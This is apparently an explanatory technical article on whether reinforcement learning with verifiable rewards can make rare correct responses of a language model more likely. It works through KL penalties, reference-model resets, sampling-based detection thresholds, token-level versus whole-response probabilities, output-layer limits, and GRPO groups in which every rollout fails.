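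This happens because a policy gradient changes each response's score in proportion to its current probability. Each zero-reward response is so rare that its score hardly moves. The policy moves away from these responses mainly by raising the runner-up's score, which in a softmax also takes probability from the best response. Average reward rises throughout this stage. Once the runner-up dominates, the best response is so rare that its gradient is almost zero.

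A KL penalty toward the base model doesn't prevent the collapse, because the penalty must be weak for the optimum to lie within ε of the maximum reward. In this problem β must be at least (log 4)/(3ε), or about 460 for ε = 0.001. A penalty that weak strongly counteracts the collapse only after the best response has become exponentially rare. Yet the optimum of the same objective gives the best response a higher probability than the base model does.

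RLVR with binary (right-or-wrong) rewards avoids this problem on any single prompt that has a correct response. The average reward there equals the probability of an optimal response, so coverage can't get worse while reward improves. The theorem applies more directly to graded rewards, such as the fraction of tests that a program passes. With binary rewards, a rare correct response can still lose probability to more common correct ones, but C counts them all as equally good.

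### Resetting the reference model

Huang and colleagues' remedy is to replace the reference model periodically with the latest policy. Each reset starts a new problem with its own tilt, and the tilts add up. If training solved each problem exactly, the policy after n resets would be

$$\pi_n(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\mathrm{base}}(y \mid x)\, e^{n \beta R(y)}$$

With a fixed reference model and β = 1, a success probability of one in a million can rise only to 2.7 in a million. If the reference is reset to the current policy after each round, fourteen rounds at the same β raise the probability to 55%. A strong penalty with resets therefore limits how far the policy moves in each round but not over the whole run. Exact support never changes, because each round multiplies the previous probabilities by positive numbers.

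Real training solves each round only approximately. A second theorem of Huang and colleagues allows for errors of up to

$$\frac{1}{64\, C_{\mathrm{base}}\, T^2 \log(eT)}$$

in KL divergence in each of T rounds. Within that tolerance, the final policy's average reward falls short of the maximum by at most $\log(2C_{\mathrm{base}})/(\beta T)$. On most prompts, every intermediate policy also produces an optimal response at least half as often as the base model does. The tolerance is demanding: with a $C_{\mathrm{base}}$ of 6 and 14 rounds, it is about 4 × 10⁻⁶ nats.

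Huang and colleagues illustrate the difference in a simulation with 102 responses, again using exact gradients. The best response has a reward of 1 and a starting probability of 1/16, a second has a reward of 0.8 and a starting probability of 1/3, and the other 100 have zero reward. With a fixed reference model and a β of 23.6, training first reached an average reward of 0.99 after 7,364 steps. With a much stronger penalty (a β of 0.78), resetting the reference model every 100 steps cut this to 2,911 steps, and resetting it every 10 steps cut it to 520. Without resets, the optimum at that β has an average reward of about 0.47. They chose these rewards and probabilities to make the plateau easy to see, so the size of the gain doesn't indicate how much resets would help a language model.

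Developers already reset reference models. Huang and colleagues list *ProRL* and DeepSeek-R1, DeepSeek's reasoning model, as runs with periodic resets, and note that *DeepSeekMath* replaced its reference model whenever it retrained its reward model. *ProRL* reports that the penalty toward a fixed reference model can come to dominate the loss and slow the policy's updates. These runs resemble the theory only loosely. Developers commonly take one to four gradient steps on each batch of rollouts, which is far from solving each round accurately. The full convergence guarantees also assume that training adjusts only the weights on fixed features, and they treat a whole response as a single choice.

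Resets also don't make it easier to find a rare success initially. Huang and colleagues' guarantee for a version of PPO with resets and no clipping requires a number of samples proportional to $C_{\mathrm{base}}$, apart from logarithmic factors. If the correct responses to each prompt have a total probability of one in a million, $C_{\mathrm{base}}$ is a million, even though 14 rounds of tilting would make them common.

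## Effective support under a finite number of samples

An algorithm that learns from its own samples has to draw a correct response before it can reward one. This is a practical limit, even though neither the softmax nor the KL penalty stops a rare correct response from becoming common. One way to measure the limit is a policy's effective support, which is the set of responses it can be expected to produce within a stated number of samples. The boundary of this set depends on numbers that a researcher chooses.

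### The detection threshold

Let s be the success probability on a question. The chance of at least one success in n independent samples is the pass@k formula with n in place of k:

$$1 - (1 - s)^n$$

This chance rises smoothly with s, so a boundary needs a second number, the acceptable chance α of missing the success. A success is then within reach if $(1-s)^n \le \alpha$, which means

$$s \ge 1 - \alpha^{1/n}$$

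*Minerva* (2026), a paper on training models for cyber threat intelligence, calls this kind of cutoff a detectability threshold. The table shows how much the threshold changes with the two choices.

| Samples | Success probability needed for a 50% chance of detection | Needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 4.2% | 17.1% |
| 64 | 1.1% | 4.6% |
| 256 | 0.27% | 1.2% |
| 1,024 | 0.068% | 0.29% |
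| 8,192 | 0.0085% | 0.037% |

For small probabilities, the 95% threshold is about 3/n. *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (2026) applies the same arithmetic to memorized text and calculates that one case would require 3 × 10²¹ samples. That corresponds to a probability of about 10⁻²¹ per sample, which is positive but far too small to observe.

A correct response whose probability is below the threshold can still be sampled. At half the 95% threshold, the chance of sampling it at least once is about 78%, and at a tenth of the threshold it is about 26%, whatever the number of samples. Wu and colleagues overlook this in version 3 of their paper. Their "empirical support preservation" theorem states that RLVR cannot raise a correct response's probability above a small threshold if it starts below that threshold. The proof assumes that such a response "will not be sampled as a positive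 example", but it can be sampled whenever its probability is above zero. The proof therefore shows at most that such a rise is unlikely in a given run, and how unlikely depends on how far below the threshold the response starts.

### What a run of failures shows

In practice s is unknown. Suppose an experimenter draws n samples and sees no success. If s were greater than $1 - \alpha^{1/n}$, the probability of this result would be below α, so the experimenter can exclude such values at a confidence level of 1 − α. The formula is the same as before, but here it gives an upper confidence bound on s.

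Wu and colleagues work through the case of 8,192 samples, one of their budgets for mathematics. If all of them fail, the success probability could still be as high as 0.00037 at 95% confidence. It could also be 10⁻²⁰, since the data give no positive lower bound. Drug regulators approximate the same upper bound as 3/n when a side effect never occurred in a trial of n patients. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* describes this "rule of 3" and warns that a drug may still cause a side effect that did not appear in a trial.

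Training groups are much smaller than 8,192 samples, so their failures are weaker evidence. After 16 failed rollouts, the upper bound on the success rate is 13.4% at 90% confidence and 17.1% at 95%. *REIN* (2026), which trains models to abstain from questions they cannot answer, classifies a question as beyond the model's boundary when 16 rollouts all fail. It rechecks these questions with 64 rollouts and cautions that even 64 failures do not establish that the model lacks the knowledge.

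More samples do change such labels, but by less and less. In *Nice Fold or Hero Call* (2026), 19.31% of the questions with no success in 8 rollouts gained one by the 16th. Another 0.43% gained one between 16 and 24 rollouts, and none did between 24 and 32. The paper concludes that labels based on 16 rollouts are largely stable, but notes that very rare successes may go unseen. Many questions may have such successes. If all the remaining questions had the same success probability, a rate of 0.43% per eight rollouts would imply a probability of roughly 0.05% per rollout, and 8,192 samples would almost certainly find a success on each question. Real questions differ in their success probability, so this calculation only illustrates how labels can be stable at 32 rollouts and still change by 8,192.

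The bound also applies to one question at a time. If 100 questions each had a success probability of 0.00037, about five of them would show no success in 8,192 samples. To have 95% confidence that all 100 bounds hold, an experimenter has to use a smaller α for each question, which raises each bound to about 0.00093.

For a whole benchmark, the corresponding quantity is the share of questions that a model could ever solve. Ye (2026), in *Variance-adaptive confidence regions for fixed-benchmark binomial mixtures, with application to LLM evaluation*, shows that repeated sampling gives only a useful lower bound on this share. Every question solved at least once counts, but any unsolved question may still have a tiny positive success probability, so the upper bound stays close to 100%. The same holds for pass@k when k is much larger than the number of samples drawn. Estimates that extrapolate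 further get their precision from an assumption about how success probabilities vary across questions.

### Three definitions

Researchers have drawn the boundary around different things. In version 3 of their paper, Wu and colleagues apply a threshold ε to each correct response separately. If $\mathcal{C}$ is the set of correct responses to a prompt, the effective support is

$$\{\, y \in \mathcal{C} : \pi(y \mid x) > \epsilon \,\}$$

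In the October 2026 text of the paper, they apply the threshold to the question's success probability instead:

$$s(x) = \sum_{y \in \mathcal{C}} \pi(y \mid x) > \epsilon$$

*F-GRPO* (2026) works with the same total, and *Minerva* applies its detection threshold to it.

In *Verifier-Induced Support Reshaping in On-Policy Optimization*, Wei, Su and colleagues (2026) study whether training on one task leaves a model able to learn another. They define "effective rewardable support" as the successful responses that a policy can reach within a fixed rollout budget. To measure it, they draw 32 responses to each prompt and record whether any succeeds. This test has no explicit probability threshold, and the result for a single prompt depends partly on luck. If each response has a 2% chance of success, the prompt passes 48% of the time.

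The definitions can give opposite results. Suppose a question has 10,000 different correct responses, each with a probability of one in a million, so that the success probability is 1%. Take ε = 0.00037, the 95% threshold for 8,192 samples. Each correct response has a probability far below ε, but the success probability is about 27 times ε. In 8,192 samples, the model would produce about 82 correct responses, nearly all different, while any particular correct response would have only a 0.8% chance of appearing.

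The table shows the answer to this question for two possible outcomes of training. In one, all the correct responses become 100 times more likely. In the other, one correct response rises to 0.1% and the rest become negligible.

| Policy | Success probability | Correct responses above ε | Question above ε? | Chance of a success in 32 rollouts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 1% | 0 | Yes | 27.5% |
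| All correct responses rise equally | 100% | 0 | Yes | 100% |
| One rises, the rest vanish | 0.1% | 1 | Yes | 3.2% |

Under the single-response definition, a model that always answers correctly can have an empty effective support, and a model can expand its effective support while becoming ten times less accurate. This is plausible in practice because almost any particular long response is rare, even when the model reliably reaches the right answer in varying wordings.

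The question-level threshold avoids this, and Wu and colleagues measured it even though their definition concerned single responses. Their counts for mathematics add up to 1,547, the number of problems in the six benchmarks they used. However, if a model keeps one familiar solution to a question and loses every unusual one, the question stays above the threshold, so a researcher interested in the variety of solutions needs a different unit, such as a method of proof.

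The rollout-budget definition is closest to the conditions of training, because the algorithm learns from successes that actually occur. However, each measurement is noisy, so an average over many prompts is more reliable than the result for a single prompt.

### Training budget and evaluation budget

The number of samples in an evaluation can differ greatly from the number that training draws on the same question. Suppose the success probability is 0.0001, and a training run visits the question 100 times with 16 rollouts each time. If nothing else changes that probability, the chance of ever seeing a success is

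$$1 - 0.9999^{1600} \approx 15\%$$

An evaluation with 8,192 samples has a 56% chance of including a success, so researchers would probably count the question as one the base model can solve, but training would probably never sample a solution. If training then fails to improve the model's performance on the question, that result reflects the training budget as well as the algorithm. With 256 samples, the evaluation has a 2.5% chance of including a success, so researchers would usually count the question as unsolvable even though training has a 15% chance of sampling a solution.

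A 15% chance for one question can matter over a whole run. If the training set contained 1,000 such questions, about 148 would yield at least one success. Each success would also update parameters that the other questions share.

### How the boundary moves

Doubling the number of samples roughly halves the detection threshold, so the effective support of an unchanged model grows with the computing power available. On a graph-coloring task, Wu and colleagues found that the base model's coverage rose from 4% at 16 samples to 90% at 4,096. Which problems the base model "can" solve therefore depends on how many samples are drawn.

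Training also moves the boundary by changing the policy. If the success probability is $s_t$ at visit t and each visit draws G rollouts, the chance of at least one success over the run is

$$1 - \prod_t (1 - s_t)^G \approx 1 - \exp\left(-G \sum_t s_t\right)$$

So the chance of seeing a success depends on the sum of the success probabilities over all visits. In the example above, suppose training on other questions doubles the success probability, initially 0.0001, after every 20 visits. The chance of seeing a success in 1,600 rollouts then rises from 15% to 63%. If training on other questions halves the probability at the same intervals, the chance falls to 6%.

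Questions share parameters in a real network, so training on some questions can raise or lower the probability of success on another before its first success. Wei and colleagues observed a harmful case, in which training on mathematics reduced the number of instruction-following prompts that the model answered successfully at least once in 32 samples, even though its average success rate across all the instruction-following prompts rose.

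According to *Minerva*, a policy crosses the threshold in a finite expected time if a separate procedure keeps supplying successful responses with some positive probability and each update on such a response raises the logarithm of the success probability by a fixed amount. If that amount is 0.1, about 75 updates would raise a question's success probability from 0.01% to the 17.1% needed for a 95% chance of at least one success in 16 rollouts. The argument assumes that the initial probability is positive, so the paper presents it as a result about detectability, not about expanding exact support. Whether actual updates produce such steady gains has to be tested empirically.

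### What a testable claim specifies

A claim that reinforcement learning preserves effective support can be tested only if it specifies the unit, the threshold, the decoding settings, the number of samples and the verifier. Changing any of these can change the conclusion for the same pair of models.

The unit may be a single response, a question, or the share of solvable questions in a benchmark. Ye adds that a claim about the questions in a particular benchmark is less uncertain than a claim about the wider population of tasks they represent. A strict threshold also creates artificial jumps, because a negligible change in probability can move a question across it. Ye's gradual alternative counts a question with success probability s as min(s/δ, 1), where δ is the threshold, so a question with half the threshold probability counts as half solved. With δ = 1/k, pass@k always lies between 63%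 and 100% of this measure.

Decoding settings change the probability of sampling a solution. Suppose a solution needs a token with a probability of 1%, and a single other token has the remaining 99%. Lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.6 reduces the needed token's probability to 0.047%. The length limit also matters. *A Relative-Budget Theory for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) defines success probability as the chance of reaching a correct solution within a limit of H tokens.

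The verifier decides which responses count as successes, and its errors matter more as the sampling budget grows. *Mining or Synthesis?* (2026) points out that drawing more samples makes it more likely that a wrong response passes an imperfect check and enters the training data. A policy can also reach a correct answer by guessing. Answers in the American Invitational Mathematics Examination are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a policy that wrote one at random would be right with probability 0.001, which is above the 0.00037 threshold. In 8,192 attempts, it would almost certainly be right at least once. Ye therefore advises against setting δ so low that guessing can reach it.

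A verifier can also reject a correct answer because of its format. Wu and colleagues removed spaces from the palindromes that base models wrote, because the checker would otherwise have marked them wrong. Without such corrections, a trained model that had only learned the expected format would appear to have gained new solutions.

Even when all of this is fixed, chance alone can produce apparent gains and losses. Suppose the base and trained models both have a success probability of 0.0001 on a question, and a researcher draws 8,192 samples from each. There is a 25% chance that only the trained model succeeds, which looks like an expansion of support, and a 25% chance that only the base model does, which looks like a loss.

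A testable version of the claim might be that a base model's success probability on one mathematics question is below 0.00037, and that it remains below that value after a training run with 1,600 rollouts on the question. Both models would be sampled at temperature 1 with no truncation and a limit of 32,768 tokens, and a program would check the final answers. If 8,192 samples from the base model all fail, they support the first part at 95% confidence. A single success from the trained model would not refute the second part, because a model exactly at the threshold produces an average of three successes in 8,192 samples. The trained model would need at least seven successes in 8,192 samples to show, at the same confidence, that its success probability has risen above the threshold.

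## Single tokens and whole responses

A claim about support can also concern something smaller than a response. A researcher can ask how probable each token is in its context, meaning after the prompt and all the tokens that precede it. The same solution can look common by this measure and hopelessly rare as a whole. Suppose a solution depends on twenty particular choices, each with a probability of 0.3 when the model reaches it, and the model writes the rest with certainty. The probability of the solution is

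$$0.3^{20} \approx 3.5 \times 10^{-11}$$

or about 3.5 in 100 billion. At any one of the twenty choices, 16 attempts would include the right token with a probability of 99.7%. Seeing the whole solution with a probability of 95% would take about 86 billion samples.

Training can change this without making any improbable token probable. If it raises the probability of each choice from 0.3 to 0.9, the probability of the solution rises to 12%, about 3.5 billion times its starting value. The model has only reordered token options it already had, but it now regularly gives a solution that no realistic number of samples from the base model would have contained.

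### What changes at the level of tokens

In *Sparse but Critical*, Meng, Huang and colleagues (2026) compared the base model Qwen2.5-32B with two models trained from it by RLVR. One was trained with DAPO, the variant of GRPO without a KL penalty, and the other, SimpleRL, with more conventional GRPO. They took the trained models' responses to problems from the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME) and calculated the base and trained models' next-token probability distributions at every position. The two distributions were almost identical at more than 83% of positions for DAPO and more than 98% for SimpleRL.

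Even where the distributions clearly differed, the trained model's most probable token was among the base model's top three in over 80% of cases for DAPO and over 90% for SimpleRL. About 5% of DAPO's most probable tokens at these positions had a probability below 1% in the base model, compared with almost none of SimpleRL's.

These few changes account for most of the gain in accuracy. Meng and colleagues let the base model write responses but drew the next token from the trained model wherever the two models' distributions differed enough. With SimpleRL, changing about 38 tokens per response, or 4%, raised accuracy from 8% to over 25%, matching the trained model. With DAPO, changing about 280 tokens raised it from 8% to over 44%. Replacing 29 tokens in each SimpleRL response with the base model's tokens brought accuracy back down to about 8%.

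Meng and colleagues conclude that RLVR mostly selects among tokens that were already plausible. Their data support this for individual tokens, but the same doesn't follow for whole responses, because a response's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities. If each of 38 tokens became only twice as probable, a response containing all of them would become about 275 billion times as probable.

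The 5% figure matters more over a whole response. Suppose a response has 200 positions where the models clearly differ, and it uses the DAPO model's most likely token at each. About ten of those tokens would have a base probability below 1%, and together they would give the whole response a base probability below 1 in 10²⁰. Meng and colleagues suggest that promoting these rare tokens may contribute to better reasoning. Their comparison follows the trained models' responses, so it gives little evidence of how often the base model would reach the same contexts.

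### Why the claim cannot be about particular responses

Applied to whole responses, the claim excludes far too much. Wu and colleagues measured DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, the base model for *ProRL*, on five mathematics benchmarks. Its responses averaged 10,422 tokens, and the entropy of the next token averaged 0.44 nats. Entropy is the average of minus the log-probability of a sampled token, so the log-probability of a typical response is roughly

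$$-0.44 \times 10{,}422 \approx -4{,}600$$

The response therefore has a probability of about $e^{-4600}$, or 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰. At 0.44 nats per token, a response falls below 0.00037, the detection threshold for 8,192 samples, after about 18 tokens. By that standard, typical long responses are outside the model's effective support, even when the model has just generated them.

The exponent is only an estimate. Multiplying two averages ignores any relationship between length and entropy, and the product varies widely by benchmark, with about 2,400 nats on MATH500 and 7,400 on AIME 2024. Wu and colleagues also sampled at temperature 0.6 with top-p 0.95, then calculated entropy by running the model over the finished responses. Those settings favor probable tokens, so the sampled responses were probably less rare than estimated. But even if the exponent were ten times too large, the probability would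 still be about 10⁻²⁰⁰.

Typical responses are almost as rare after training. The *ProRL* model averages 0.52 nats per token and 6,479 tokens per response, so a typical response has a probability of about $e^{-3400}$. Even on a prompt from its training set, nearly every long response it gives must therefore be one it never sampled during training. The average accuracy of a single response still rose from 54.5% for the base model to 65.4% for *ProRL*. RLVR could hardly improve long-form reasoning like this if unsampled responses could not gain probability.

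A useful claim about support therefore has to be about a class of responses. The question-level threshold uses the class of responses that reach a correct answer, but a class could also be all responses that use a certain method or begin a certain way. A token's probability in context also describes classes, because it is the share of responses with a given beginning that continue with that token.

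The graph-coloring task on which the base model needed thousands of samples shows how a class can become common. *ProRL* solved 88% of these problems with a single sample. Wu and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that the base model handled many of the individual steps but rarely combined them into a complete solution. If a model colored each of the 20 vertices in these graphs correctly with an independent probability of 71%, it would solve about 0.1% of the graphs. At 99.4%, it would solve 89%.

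### Successes that share a beginning

Because a language model builds responses token by token, rewarding one correct response can raise the probability of another that the model has never sampled, even if the model shares no parameters between contexts. Suppose a prompt asks for a prime number between 70 and 100, and the model writes its answer as two digits, each a separate token. It can give four responses. "71", "73" and "97" are correct, and "91" is wrong because it equals 7 × 13.

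The model begins with "9" 90% of the time and "7" 10% of the time. After "7", it writes "1" 90% of the time and "3" 10% of the time. After "9", it nearly always writes "1". It has separate adjustable scores for the first token, the token after "7" and the token after "9". A group of eight rollouts contains seven copies of "91" and one "71", so each "91" has an advantage of −0.38 and the "71" has an advantage of 2.65, as in the earlier example. The table shows the result of one update with a learning rate of 1. The last column shows the result of the same update for a policy that has one score for each whole response.

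| Response | Before | Rollouts | After, scores for each token in context | After, one score per response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "91" (wrong) | 89% | 7 | 81.4% | 81.5% |
| "71" (correct) | 9% | 1 | 16.0% | 16.0% |
| "73" (correct) | 1% | 0 | 1.67% | 1.27% |
| "97" (correct) | 1% | 0 | 0.92% | 1.27% |

In the token-by-token policy, "73" became two-thirds more likely although no rollout contained it. The update raised the probability of starting with "7" from 10% to 17.7%, which helps every response that starts that way. It also lowered the probability of "3" after "7", but only from 10% to 9.4%. "97" was just as rare and was also absent from the rollouts, but it became less likely because it starts with "9".

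When each response has its own separate score, rewarding "71" can't raise the probability of "73" more than that of "97". Neither score changes, and both probabilities rise by the same 27% only because the sampled responses together lost probability. A proof about this kind of policy therefore doesn't establish what happens in a model that writes one token at a time.

A shared beginning doesn't always help. Consider a small update that reinforces one sampled success, with two options at each step. Let p be the probability of its first token, and q the probability of its second token given the first. The unsampled response with the same first token gains probability if

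$$(1-p)^2 > q(1-q)$$

The right-hand side is never more than 1/4, so the unsampled response always gains probability when p is below one half. It loses probability if p and q are both 0.9. Reinforcing "71" therefore makes "73" more likely while few responses start with "7", but can make it less likely once most of them do.

In a real model, the first token can influence a much longer response. Wei and colleagues trained two models to follow instructions about the form of a response, such as its length or required keywords. On mathematics problems, this training made "Answer" the most probable first token, and the models increasingly stated an answer before working it out. Without changing any parameters, they then forced the trained models to begin with wording that led into step-by-step work. Both models solved more of the problems at least once in 32 samples.

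The reverse experiment forced base models to open with a direct answer. Qwen3-8B-Base then solved fewer problems, but the effect on Qwen2.5-Math-7B was neutral or positive. An opening can thus make a class of successful responses easier or harder to reach, depending on the model.

### A token that every solution needs

A token-level barrier arises when every correct response requires a choice that the model almost never makes. If one of the twenty choices in the earlier solution had a probability of one in a million, and the problem had no other solution, the success probability would be only one in a million even after training made the other nineteen choices certain. If all twenty choices instead start at 0.3, doubling each to 0.6 raises the solution's probability about a millionfold, to one in 27,000.

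A model's chance of choosing a useful next token is the total probability of all such tokens. A model that needs to correct a mistake might write "wait", "but" or "however", so a low probability for "wait" is a barrier only if the alternatives are also improbable or do not lead to a correction. The model may not need any of these tokens if it can avoid the mistake by taking a different route earlier.

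Training can make a token common even when it starts with a low probability. In Wei and colleagues' experiments, the opening token that instruction training made most probable on AIME problems had a median rank of 14.5 in one base model and 18 in the other, with average probabilities of 1.9% and 0.4%. The instruction training contained no AIME prompts, so the token became more probable on those problems without being sampled on them. This is possible because a network uses the same parameters in different contexts, and an update on one response changes another's log-probability in proportion to the inner product of their gradients. Wei and colleagues ran each training configuration only once, so the variation between runs is unknown.

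*Post-Training with Policy Gradients* (Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu, 2026) analyzes the difference between whole responses and single tokens mathematically. In its model, each prompt has exactly one correct response, with $N$ tokens from a vocabulary of size $k$. The likelihood quantile $L(\varepsilon)$ is roughly the lowest probability of the correct response on any prompt, after excluding the hardest fraction $\varepsilon$ of prompts. The token-level quantile $L_{\mathrm{tok}}(\varepsilon)$ applies the same definition to the least probable token in the correct response, given the correct tokens before it.

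They then count how many times training must call the reward function to bring the average error down to ε. An outcome reward checks only the finished response, while a process reward also checks each partial response. Apart from logarithmic factors, the sufficient numbers of calls are

$$\frac{1}{\gamma^2}\left(\frac{1}{L(\varepsilon)} + \frac{1}{\varepsilon}\right) \quad \text{for outcome rewards}$$

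$$\frac{1}{\gamma^2}\left(\frac{N}{L_{\mathrm{tok}}(\varepsilon)} + \frac{1}{\varepsilon}\right) \quad \text{for process rewards}$$

The margin γ measures how clearly the model's features separate correct tokens from wrong ones. Mixing in uniformly random tokens caps $1/L$ at about $k^N$ and $1/L_{\mathrm{tok}}$ at about $k$. Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu also prove that no algorithm can do substantially better with outcome rewards in the worst case, so the number of calls can grow exponentially with response length.

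With an outcome reward, the model needs about 29 billion attempts on average to find the solution with twenty choices, each of probability 0.3. With a process reward, it can try the first choice until the checker accepts it, keep that token and move on to the next. Each choice takes about 3.3 attempts on average, so the whole solution takes about 67.

To find a token that the base model almost never chooses, the algorithm draws half of its attempts uniformly from the vocabulary. With a vocabulary of 151,000 tokens, it needs at most about 302,000 attempts on average to draw any particular token. In a synthetic experiment, Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu tracked prompts whose correct response initially had a probability near zero. The average probability of the correct response rose with process rewards and stayed at zero with outcome rewards.

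The exponential bound depends heavily on the task having only one correct response, but a long mathematical solution can be worded in many ways. The theory also trains only a final linear layer on fixed features, so it doesn't account for improvements in the features. Its process reward must indicate whether every partial response is correct, whereas a typical RLVR checker evaluates only the final answer. Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu identify a serious obstacle for tasks with very few acceptable responses, but their bound doesn't show that ordinary mathematics problems have so few.

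### Limits set by the output layer

The architecture can also limit how probable a token becomes. At each position, the network summarizes the context in a hidden state h, a list of d numbers. Every token v has an output vector $w_v$ of the same length, and in the common design without an added bias its logit is the inner product

$$z_v = w_v \cdot h$$

The vocabulary often has more than 100,000 tokens, while d is usually in the thousands. The logits therefore cannot all vary independently, and an output layer with this restriction is called low-rank.

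For some arrangements of output vectors, a token can never be the most probable one in any context. Suppose the vector of token c is a weighted average of other tokens' vectors, with weights $\lambda_u$ that are positive and sum to 1. Then

$$z_c = \sum_u \lambda_u z_u \le \max_u z_u$$

whatever the hidden state is. At least one other token always has a logit as high as that of c, so the probability of c can't exceed one half. If $w_c$ is the plain average of m other vectors, the limit is 1/(m+1), because the probability of c is then the geometric mean of the other m probabilities.

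With m = 2, for example, the token can have a probability of at most one third. A token at that limit still appears often in rollouts, so the limit affects how reliable a solution can become more than whether training can find it. The limit becomes severe if a solution needs many such tokens. With ten, the solution's probability would be below one in 59,000. The analysis by Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu excludes such limits, because it assumes that some setting of the weights gives every correct token a higher logit than its alternatives.

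The limit lasts only while the output vectors are arranged this way. Full fine-tuning can move them, but methods that freeze the output layer cannot. Anyone with access to the weights can also test for the problem. If the inner product of $w_c$ with itself is larger than its inner product with every other output vector, a hidden state in the direction of $w_c$ makes c the most probable token. Random vectors with thousands of dimensions almost always pass this test, but trained vectors are not random. Even if a token passes, the earlier layers may be unable to produce the required hidden state in the context where a solution needs the token.

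## Prompts on which every sampled response fails

On a hard prompt, all the rollouts in a GRPO group may fail, and each then has an advantage of zero. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, call a group silent if its rollouts all fail or all succeed. A silent group does not make a rare correct response more likely, though updates on other prompts can. The claim about support depends on whether a prompt's groups are silent for a whole run or only on most visits.

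### What each algorithm learns from failures

GRPO subtracts the group's mean reward from each reward. When every rollout fails, the mean equals each reward, so every advantage is zero whether failures receive 0 or −1. This happens in DAPO (Qiying Yu, Zheng Zhang and colleagues, 2025), which uses rewards of 1 and −1.

In REINFORCE without a baseline, the advantage is the reward, so the reward assigned to failures matters. A reward of −1 lowers the log-probability of every sampled response, while a reward of 0 has no effect. PPO's value network predicts the reward from the prompt and the text so far, and the advantage is roughly the actual reward minus this prediction. If the network predicts 0.2 and the response fails with a reward of 0, the advantage is −0.2. As the network learns that responses to the prompt nearly always fail, its prediction approaches 0 and the updates shrink.

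| Algorithm | Reward for failure | Advantage when all rollouts fail |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 0 or −1 | 0 |
| REINFORCE, no baseline | 0 | 0 |
| REINFORCE, no baseline | −1 | −1 |
| REINFORCE, fixed baseline of 0.2 | 0 | −0.2 |
| PPO, value network predicts 0.2 | 0 | −0.2 |

A negative advantage makes the sampled failures rarer, but it doesn't identify a correct response to make more common.

A KL penalty or an entropy bonus (an extra reward for spreading probability more widely) can change the policy in all of these cases. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) describes training on 190 mathematics problems on which the base model had either succeeded in all 512 rollouts or failed in all 512. The advantages vanished, and the KL term dominated the updates.

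### The chance that a group carries signal

A group of G rollouts gives GRPO a signal if it contains at least one success and one failure. With success probability p, the chance of this is

$$1 - (1-p)^G - p^G$$

| Success probability | G = 8 | G = 16 | G = 64 | Average number of groups of 16 until one carries signal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 57% | 81% | 99.9% | 1.2 |
| 0.01 | 7.7% | 15% | 47% | 6.7 |
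| 0.001 | 0.80% | 1.6% | 6.2% | 63 |
| 0.0001 | 0.080% | 0.16% | 0.64% | 625 |

When p is small, the chance is close to Gp, so doubling the group size nearly doubles it. The doubled group requires as many samples as visiting the prompt twice at the original group size.

A low success probability can result from the prompt rather than the difficulty of the problem. *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026) reports on a small base model answering school mathematics questions. With instructions but no examples, 62.6% of its responses had the required format but only 0.08% were correct. Some repeated the question inside the answer tags. At that success rate, 99.4% of groups of eight responses would contain no correct response. A prompt with three worked examples raised the rate to 18.3%, and the formula then predicts a signal in 80% of groups.

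Both calculations treat every question as equally hard. Because $(1-p)^G + p^G$ is a convex function of p, differences in difficulty make silent groups more common at the same average success rate, so the true figure for the better prompt is probably below 80%.

### Zero in one group, positive on average

In the earlier example about prime numbers, most groups produced no update even though the true gradient was positive. A formula from Bay and Yearick makes it possible to calculate the average update for any group size. If k of the G rollouts are correct, GRPO's update on the prompt is

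$$g = \frac{\sqrt{k(G-k)}}{G}\left(\bar{s}_+ - \bar{s}_-\right)$$

Here $\bar{s}_+$ is the average gradient of the log-probability over the correct rollouts, and $\bar{s}_-$ is the same average over the wrong ones. The factor in front is the standard deviation of the group's rewards, so it is zero when all the rewards are equal and largest when half the rollouts succeed.

In the simplest case, the policy has a single parameter, the log-odds of a correct response. The difference in brackets is then 1, and averaging over all possible groups gives

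$$\mathbb{E}[g] = \frac{1}{G} \sum_{k=1}^{G-1} \binom{G}{k} p^k (1-p)^{G-k} \sqrt{k(G-k)}$$

For small p, almost every mixed group has exactly one success, and the sum is close to $p\sqrt{G-1}$. With p = 0.001 and G = 16, the expected update is about 0.0039, but about 98.4% of groups produce an update of zero, and nearly all the others produce 0.24.

If p stayed at 0.001 over 100 visits to the prompt, about one run in five would never sample a success and so would get no reward signal from this prompt. The other runs would get one or more large updates. Most groups sampled from such a prompt therefore give no gradient, but the gradient of the training objective on that prompt is not zero.

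Dividing by the standard deviation gives these rare successes more weight. Without the division, the expected update in this example would be about 0.0009, and GRPO's is roughly four times as large. With infinitely large groups, GRPO's expected update would be $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, or 0.032. A group of 16 achieves only 12% of that because it rarely contains a success.

### A bound from the spread of rewards

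An algorithm that could calculate the expected gradient exactly would still learn slowly on such prompts. Razin, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Vanishing Gradients in Reinforcement Finetuning of Language Models*, proved this for rewards between −1 and 1. If V is the average reward on a prompt and STD(R) is the standard deviation of the reward under the policy, then

$$\|\nabla V\| \le 6\, L\, \gamma\; \mathrm{STD}(R)^{2/3}$$

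L is the length of the response, and γ measures how much a small change in the parameters can change the logits at any position. The bound holds no matter how low the average reward is, so the gradient can vanish while the policy still performs poorly.

The reason becomes clear if V serves as the baseline. The gradient is then the average of $(R - V)\,\nabla \log \pi$. When almost all the probability belongs to responses with the same reward, $R - V$ is close to zero for those responses, and the others are too rare to add much. The gradient of the log-probability can't grow to compensate, because with a softmax its length is at most $\sqrt{2}\,L\gamma$. Combining these facts gives a simpler and tighter bound:

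$$\|\nabla V\| \le \sqrt{2}\, L\, \gamma\; \mathbb{E}|R - V| \le \sqrt{2}\, L\, \gamma\; \mathrm{STD}(R)$$

For rewards of 0 and 1, $\mathbb{E}|R - V|$ equals $2p(1-p)$, so the gradient shrinks at least in proportion to the success probability $p$. When $p$ is one in a million, the gradient is at most about $2.8 \times 10^{-6}\,L\gamma$, compared with $0.06\,L\gamma$ from the original bound.

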